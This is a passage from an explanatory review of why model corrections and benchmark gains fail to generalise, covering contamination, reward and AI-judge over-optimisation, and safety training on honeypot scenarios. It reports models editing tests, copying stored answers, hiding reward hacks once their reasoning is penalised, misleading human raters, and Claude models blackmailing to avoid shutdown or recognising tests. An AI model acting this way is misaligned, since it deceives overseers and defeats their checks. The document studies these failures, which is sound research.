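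The evidence that the gains extend to the other half of the benchmark is stronger than the evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks. True Detective is so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored 28% before training, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so it could have improved at detective stories without scoring higher. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. The closest match is between MBPP and HumanEval, which both ask for short Python functions. Training on equivalents of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score.

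Some of the gain on MuSR also came from imitating a better reasoner. When the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked answers, scores rose to about 82% instead of 87%. To check whether similar subject matter alone could explain the gains, the researchers trained on the texts in Olmo's data that most resembled MuSR without being equivalent to it. The score barely changed, but even the closest of those texts weren't very similar to the mysteries, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

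In a further experiment, the researchers mixed equivalents into ordinary training data at what they considered a realistic rate. They had estimated that an MBPP problem has about four equivalents in every 10,000 training examples. So they took 10,000 ordinary examples and replaced 500 of them with equivalents of 125 MuSR questions, four for each. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained on ordinary data alone:

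| Model | Ordinary data | With equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

Olmo showed no gain after five passes, and it later led partly because the model trained on ordinary data got worse. Olmo's score on True Detective stayed flat, while Qwen3's rose modestly. The rate is also less realistic than it sounds, because it comes from simple programming exercises. The search had found no equivalents of MuSR, yet murder mysteries made up 5% of the mixture.

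Even so, the experiments confirm that held-out questions from the same pool are a poor safeguard. This matters for corrections because developers often deliberately create equivalents of test questions by modelling training conversations on the test that revealed the fault.

### Practice on the same kind of task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines how models can gain an advantage on a benchmark even without seeing its questions. Developers know what the popular benchmarks look like, and some add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data or choose that data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

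They tested 56 base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet turned into assistants, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the formula

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r, and α is the rate at which they rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much better newer models score than older ones with the same pretraining computation. This difference was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

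The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers gave practice only to copies of the older models, which recreated a gap of similar size. Giving all the models further practice then removed that gap.

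The adjustment moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings, with one moving 21 places, and by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU rankings. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families scored about as well as expected given their compute.

Training on practice examples also helped explain one kind of apparent emergence, in which small models show no sign of an ability and larger ones suddenly do. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² computing operations. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Many of the smaller models apparently had some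 of the relevant knowledge before the practice but couldn't yet use it on the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the aftermath of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison works well for multiple-choice tests, where practice mostly teaches a way of answering, but less well for GSM8K, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems also teaches mathematics. Even if an older model catches up after this training, the newer model may originally have been better at mathematics. The remedy also needs computing power, and suitable practice data may not be available for every task.

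### Familiarity with the answer format

The same researchers could separate knowledge from familiarity with the format on MMLU by scoring the models in two ways. In the standard test, the model sees the question with four answers and picks one. In cloze scoring, the model sees only the question, and the scorer checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most probable continuation. With cloze scoring, the newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared.

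The reverse also held on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally use cloze scoring. Newer models had no advantage on them until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, which produced a gap about as large as the one on MMLU. Both versions asked the same questions, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gap. The newer models were better at multiple choice, a skill that carries over to other multiple-choice tests but not to the same questions in another form.

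Format can matter just as much in arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits ("44 + 22 =") or in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish words and 6.8% in Italian words.

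The researchers also estimated which 1% of each model's internal units contributed most to its answers in each format. They measured the overlap between two formats by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either set. The overlap between digits and English words was 0.145, and the overlap between digits and Spanish or Italian words was about half that. Models with more overlap between digits and English did better in English (a correlation of 0.75). Training that improves a model's arithmetic in digits could therefore act mainly on parts that the model hardly uses for problems in words. These were base models that had to answer immediately after a single example, and a model that could first rewrite the problem in digits would probably do much better.

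Medical images have their own version of this problem, because datasets differ in how they label diseases. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, trained MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, to label chest X-rays. It first learned to imitate 2,000 written analyses. Reinforcement learning on another 1,000 X-rays then rewarded it for matching the dataset's labels. The researchers tested each version on CheXpert, which comes from another hospital but uses the same 14 labels as the training data, and on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which use a different labelling method. The scores are F1 scores, which fall if a model misses diseases or reports ones that aren't there, averaged over the labels:

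| Version | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Original MedGemma | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After imitating the analyses | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.346 | 0.243 |

Reinforcement learning raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Berger and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model the labelling convention rather than how to diagnose better. They suggest that developers with few resources may do better by training models to imitate carefully chosen examples.

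Their figures only partly support this. The NIH test covers only nine of CheXpert's 14 labels, and about 90% of the gain on CheXpert came from the other five, especially lung opacity, whose score rose from 0.161 to 0.743. On the nine shared labels, the average rose only from 0.264 to 0.274 on CheXpert and fell from 0.299 to 0.243 on NIH. Reinforcement learning also mainly recovered what the imitation stage had lost, since the original model scored higher than the final one on CheXpert and the same on NIH. Each test had only about 500 X-rays, so the scores for rare diseases are based on few cases.

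### Detecting exposure

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer exposure from how a model behaves. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC, which works on a whole dataset at a time:

1. For each question, measure the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its text.
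2. Put another question from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Count the share of questions for which the log-probability fell. This share is the contamination score.

The extra question usually raises the probability if the dataset is new to the model, because it shows what kind of text to expect. A model that has memorised the dataset gets no new information from the extra question, which can also disrupt its recall.

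The researchers tested CoDeC on models whose training data is known. A dataset that a model had trained on scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, compared with 76% to 90% for three older methods. A hundred questions were enough for a stable score. The comparison may have been somewhat easy, because the known training data was mostly pieces of big text collections, while the unseen data included recent benchmarks, news and websites. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, including some that were new to them, and the score rose above 90% every time.

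Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60%, so it helps to compare several models on the same dataset. The researchers tested more than 40 recent models on common benchmarks, and most scored well below 80%.

CoDeC needs the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. It can't identify which questions a model has seen or measure how many points exposure added to a benchmark score. A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that the test itself was in the training data. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model got a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had never seen. CoDeC is therefore useful for detecting shallow generalization, which a held-out half of the benchmark would miss. But fine-tuning on other question-and-answer benchmarks raised the CoDeC score for MMLU only slightly,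 so the method would largely miss practice on the same kind of task. Such practice may account for the gaps of 7 and 19 points between older and newer models.

Other methods need only the model's written answers. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts reveal the description of a SWE-bench Verified problem piece by piece, without showing the code, and check whether the model supplies details they haven't revealed. Supplying such details is strong evidence that the model was exposed to that problem. A model that supplies none may still have an inflated score, because training on equivalents of other questions in the benchmark would give it nothing to recall about this one.

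## Optimising for a grader: reward models, AI judges, code tests and people

New questions expose a system that memorised a test or scored well by luck, but they don't help when the grader makes consistent mistakes, because the same grader marks the new answers. The grader may be a reward model, a set of code tests, a person or an AI judge (a language model that marks another system's output against written instructions).

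Suppose an AI judge grades the hypothetical chatbot that gives in to users. The judge passes answers that correct the user with good evidence, but it also passes answers that merely sound firm. If firm-sounding answers are easier to produce, training will make them more common. This can happen even if neither the developers nor the chatbot knows about the judge's mistake, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

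### The proxy gap

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets out the terms. The true reward R(x, y) is how good output y really is for task x, and the proxy reward R̂(x, y) is the grader's score. Averaged over tasks and outputs, these give a system π a true value J(π) and a measured value Ĵ(π). The proxy gap is the difference:

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

A large gap can be harmless. A judge that scores every answer 10 points too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its scores does no damage. The change in the gap during a correction is more informative than its size. The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a proxy reward that rises while the true reward falls, but the proxy can also rise while the true reward stays flat. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so developers estimate it with expert reviews or separately written tests, which also have errors.

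Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on unseen data by the same measure, whereas over-optimisation makes a model better at satisfying the reward model, so its scores can rise on unseen prompts too. Anthropic researchers tested for over-optimisation by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a chatbot against one reward model and scored it with both. This reveals errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not biases that the human raters shared, because both reward models would learn them.

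### Three ways to raise a score

Developers can change a model's parameters, also called weights, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They can also leave the model unchanged and use best-of-n, which means generating n outputs for each task and returning the one with the highest score. Or they can rewrite the standing prompt, the instructions the model receives with every task, and keep the version that scores best.

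All three methods can exploit the same grading mistake. If a judge overrates long answers, training makes the model wordier, best-of-n picks the longest candidates, and a prompt optimiser adds an instruction to elaborate. Anyone can read a new prompt, whereas changes to weights are much harder to interpret. Even so, a one-line prompt change may alter behaviour more than a long addition does. Developers also combine the methods, so a new prompt can make a bad answer more common, best-of-n can then select it, and training on the selected answers can make it permanent.

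### How far a correction moves the model

Researchers often measure the strength of optimisation by how far it moves the model's outputs from where they started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new system's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that

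KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm appears because picking from n candidates can make any output at most n times as likely as before. The bound grows very slowly, from about 1.8 for 16 candidates to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

How far a system moves from its starting point doesn't by itself predict harm. Wahi shows this with a system that has three equally likely outputs. All three are worthless, but the grader gives the second one full marks, so the proxy gap starts at 0.33. One change raises the first output's probability to 70% and lowers the others to 15% each. The KL divergence from the original system is 0.28, and the gap falls to 0.15. Another change raises the second output's probability to 40% and lowers only the third's. The divergence is just 0.013, but the gap grows to 0.40 because the system now produces the output the grader overrates more often.

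A limit on distance still gives some protection. If the grader's errors lie within a range of width M, a move of divergence d can change the gap by at most M·√(d/2). But with M = 1, this bound still allows best-of-16 to change the gap by up to 0.96, so the limit is useful only for very small moves. Capping the number of edits to a prompt doesn't limit the divergence, because a short edit can have a large effect.

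### When the true reward peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

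As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

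Larger proxy models and more preference data improved the outcome, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, which is another reason not to compare methods by KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

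Gao and colleagues also used the curves to test whether the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If they were, the true reward would never fall. It did fall, so the errors had some other structure, such as a few kinds of answer that the proxy scored far too high.

Wahi gives a numerical example of such a structure. A model produces five kinds of answer, and the judge is badly wrong about the two rarest:

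| Answer | Share of outputs | True reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The judge is accurate to within 0.1 on 96% of the model's ordinary outputs, so a routine check would find little wrong with it. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Candidates | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
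|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With eight candidates, there is usually at least one C and no E, so selection helps a lot. With 1,000, there is almost always an E, so the judge picks it. With 87 or more candidates, the user would be better off with the model's first answer.

If the judge instead overrates A, the most common answer, the true reward falls from the start. In Wahi's version of this case, choosing between just two candidates cuts the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't always begin with improvement, so a developer can't rely on stopping at the peak.

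### Later work on reward models

Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. They used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

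Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The proof treats the quality of each answer as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of 2M random draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, so optimisation can't produce a larger gain than that. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's errors. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example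 from 600 to about 130 billion.

To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed √log M and did not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted about as well as √log M. The experiment reweighted or selected stored answers instead of training a language model, and it again used a model in place of people.

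### AI judges

An AI judge can be the grader in any of the three methods. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that rewrite prompts automatically. In one task, a model reviewed contract clauses and explained what was wrong with them, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain keywords, and the optimiser exploited this by prompting the model to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

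The exact size of that jump is doubtful. Each rate comes from a single run, and the two were probably calculated on different numbers of cases. The test sets with this kind of check had at most 19 cases, and no single number of cases up to 19 gives both percentages. The mechanism is clearer, because the check on defects was separate from the check on explanations.

Wahi's team also used an optimiser to try to correct an AI judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One early rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken prompt until a person noticed.

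Later, a judge the team had tuned on 15 code directories exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set includes the original 15, so if the judge again matched 12 of those, it matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The reference scores for those 39 came from a model calibrated on human scores, which may explain some of the difference.

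*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar failure in medicine. The judge had to detect when a clinical note left out a fact from the consultation. After 40 rounds, an optimiser had 21 candidate prompts for the judge, including the three it started with. During development, the judge with the winning prompt flagged 28.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the complete ones. On data the optimiser had not seen, it flagged 23.0% of the incomplete notes and 21.9% of the complete ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The development percentages match 10 out of 35 and 2 out of 22, so the development set may have been that small. If it was, luck in choosing the winning prompt could explain much of the drop in performance.

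Changing the judge can also show how much of a correction depended on it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a prompt meant to reduce unsafe overconfidence in diagnoses. Overconfidence fell by 24.7 points when scored by the original judge, but by 13.1 points, about half as much, when scored by a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. In another study the paper describes, a model was trained with points for each item on a medical checklist. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria that were not part of the training.

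Optimising for a judge can still bring real improvement. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge called Umbrela to reorder the results of search systems, and human assessors found the new order better. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, twelve systems got above 0.95, while human assessments put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela could also no longer rank the systems reliably. Its rankings differed from the human ones on which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before reordering.

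### People as graders

Replacing the AI judge with people changes which grading mistakes a system can exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to persuade human evaluators with limited time that its wrong answers are correct.

One possible cause is an imperfect reward, so the researchers also trained models with a perfect one. The question-answering model earned a reward only for correct answers, and the programming model only for code that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Because the reward did not depend on the quality of explanations, evaluators often found the question-answering model's explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. A developer who relied on approval could therefore have rejected the improved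 model in favour of one that had become more persuasive.

Ordinary users mostly rate whether they like an answer, while the evaluators in these experiments were trying to check it. Lambert writes that in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the signal from users' ratings overpowered the main rewards. He suspects that reinforcement learning favours whichever objective is easiest to raise. When a user described feeling like both a god and a prophet, the updated model called this "incredibly powerful". Expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt off", and theirs was the only assessment that didn't depend on approval ratings or on tests that ignored sycophancy.

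Meta released Llama 4 in the same month and advertised second place on Chatbot Arena. The model that earned this rank was an "experimental chat version" tuned for Arena voters. Lambert describes its answers as long, full of emoji and relentlessly enthusiastic. The version Meta released to the public behaved quite differently and ranked far down the leaderboard when the Arena later tested it. The advertised score fairly measured what voters thought of the experimental version, but it was a poor guide to the model people could download.

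Length is especially easy to exploit, because people tend to see longer answers as more thorough. AI judges also tend to favour longer answers. According to Lambert, developers exploited this so much that AlpacaEval, a test marked by an AI judge, added a correction for length.

### Code tests

A program can pass code tests without doing what the developers wanted, even though these tests don't reward enthusiasm or long answers. NIST, the US standards agency, has collected cases of models exploiting such loopholes. The evaluation organisation METR saw models modify the tests or the scoring code, or find an existing answer that the grader used to check their work. On SWE-bench Verified, some models found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. Scale AI, a company that also tests models, caught some models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access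 to a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating by making versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Models that are better at programming are also better at finding loopholes, so a code test that worked for one generation may not work for the next.

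An impossible task of this kind accidentally exposed cheating in Wahi's experiments. One of 47 contract-review cases was faulty and required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The models passed all 47, including that one, because they had found stored copies of the expected answers. The pass rate was 68.1% without access to those files.

NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no written rule and the model didn't know it was doing anything wrong. This definition is suitable for evaluating corrections, because a score that rises through a loophole is misleading whether or not the model knew.

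### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions that they are taking a shortcut. Developers could try to correct the shortcuts by penalising reasoning that mentions them, but the grader would then be scoring the written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a model's reasoning came under this kind of pressure.

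During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that training had removed three-fifths of the shortcuts, when by this count they had increased by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning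 caused the fall in mentions.

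## Safety training on scenarios that resemble the safety test

Even with a sound grader, a correction can fail on new cases because the training covers only situations like those in the test. The best-documented case in safety training began in 2025, when Anthropic published tests of AI agents, models that act on their own through tools such as email. The tests were honeypot scenarios, invented situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In the best-known scenario, the model is an assistant at a fictional company. It receives information that it is about to be shut down and that it could prevent this by blackmailing an executive.

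Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), and models from other developers also used it. Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Older Claude models misbehaved in these too, although Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) says the company had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

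Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in a longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, examined whether training had accidentally rewarded the misconduct or whether it had come from pretraining and survived the safety training. They think the second explanation is largely right. Most of Claude 4's safety training was on chats in which the model had no tools. When the researchers repeated a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, misconduct fell slightly and then levelled off.

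Some researchers suggest that a model falls back on its pretraining in situations that its safety training doesn't cover, and treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. Many of the stories it has read are about badly behaved AIs. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

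### Training on similar scenarios

To correct the misconduct, the researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI had not taken the opportunity. The average misconduct rate on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training examples closely resembled the tests. Choosing transcripts with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training worked even less well, probably because that model was also bad at evaluating conduct in such settings.

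Next, they kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. When generating the new answers, they gave the model an extra instruction, such as to be open about its uncertainty, to argue against unjust rules without breaking them, and to leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 saw only the scenarios and the answers. The misconduct rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a training set almost three times as large.

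Two sample answers illustrate the difference. In one, written without the extra instruction, an AI that inspects damaged boats spends most of its analysis on a rival system's poor safety record, then rules out sabotage in a couple of sentences. In the other, an AI faces an unfair comparison with a rival. It considers its obligations at length and decides to object openly and through the proper channels. Both AIs act correctly, but the second gives much fuller reasons. (These reasons are part of the visible answer, since the researchers had switched off the models' hidden reasoning.)

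### Ethical advice to users

In the most efficient training set, which didn't resemble the tests at all, a user has an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude has nothing to gain or lose and takes no action itself. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people with knowledge of the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

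Three million tokens of this advice had about the same effect on the tests as 85 million tokens of similar scenarios:

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, fuller reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, fuller reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
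| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without rewriting the answers | about 3 million | 19% |

(Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the advice cut misconduct "to zero", but their later comparisons imply about 1%.)

The result in the last row also depended on how the advice was written. Claude wrote a user's question, revised it and drafted an answer. It then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Skipping the question revision raised misconduct only to 2%, which was within the margin of error, but skipping the answer rewrite raised it to 19%, hardly better than no extra training.

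Most of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the answers, and using data that differed from the test was not enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe a similar rewriting step for the honeypot answers, so the 28-fold difference in data may come partly from better answers, not only from the change of subject. A fairer comparison would put both kinds of answers through the same rewriting.

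The same problem affects the conclusion that teaching reasons works better than showing correct actions. The two 30-million-token sets both showed correct actions but had very different results, which supports the conclusion. But the extra instruction changed the whole answer, including its tone and attitude to authority, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

### Behaviour outside the test scenarios

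The researchers also ran a behavioural audit, in which one model invents a wide range of situations for another and a judge scores how the second model behaves. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypot tests had cut misconduct on those tests by up to 21 points, but it did not reduce misconduct in the audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misconduct.

Two of Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had trained on scenarios that resembled the safety test. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 test prompts. But Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on such scenarios.

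This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment on Sonnet 4, because the released models differ in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5 also clearly improved on its predecessors outside the honeypots. Anthropic reported that it had better audit scores on every measure of harmful independent action and that its cooperation with misuse fell by more than half. Other parts of its training evidently carried over, and it compares poorly only with later models.

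Even its near-zero blackmail rate may be too low, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition. Anthropic writes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But the company declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because that model also often recognised the tests, according to its system card, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

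Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the test sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). If the test covers nearly all the situations in which the fault occurs, few remain that the correction could miss. A test for blackmail in a fictional company is different. Nobody expects that exact situation to arise, so the test is useful only as a sign of how a model behaves when its goals conflict with ethics. Training on it can stop the blackmail without fixing the broader fault, which then becomes harder to detect.

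The distinction is sound, but developers often have to choose a correction before they know how broad a fault is. Anthropic did not know at first what was causing the blackmail or which corrections would work beyond the scenarios it had tested. The researchers hadn't trained on the audit, so its results were able to show that the first approach was too narrow.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

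The researchers also tried to teach the constitution more directly. They trained base models on AI-written documents about it, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chats. Training on more than 300 million tokens of these documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs cut it from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test and come from models with much less chat training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% and 1% above.

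None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 of them to the earlier documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers designed the stories to portray good mental health, with characters who set boundaries and stay calm under criticism, but they don't know whether that mattered. They think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

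A model could memorise the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared models trained on different sets of documents. Those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. This makes pure memorisation unlikely, although the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed.

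Later training can also undo a correction. The researchers took four versions of a small model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better before this training still behaved better after it.

Another experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* changed the setting of ordinary safety training but kept the users' requests, which were mostly harmful and originally appeared in a plain chat. The researchers added descriptions of tools the model did not need and made the system prompts more varied. With these changes, misconduct on the honeypot tests fell faster during training. The paper's introduction calls the effect substantial, while its results section calls it "small but significant". Either way, it fits the idea that Claude 4's safety training had been tied too closely to plain chats.

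### Safety training limited to chat

Anthropic had seen a similar split between chat and agent work in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with loopholes. Once the models learned to exploit the loopholes, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with people who had harmful aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

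MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training on chat prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct disappeared from the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agent work. A developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the training had removed all the misconduct.

More varied safety training worked better. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting loopholes is allowed. The model is then less likely to treat the behaviour as disobedience and extend it to other situations. The method reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

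Dubiński and colleagues tested whether corrections like these leave misconduct that appears only in response to particular cues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws, which is known to cause misconduct in unrelated conversations. To correct this, they fine-tuned the model again on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. On eight ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, misconduct fell almost to zero. When the instructions asked for each answer as a Python string, which resembled the original code training, the misconduct rate was still only about 0.4%.

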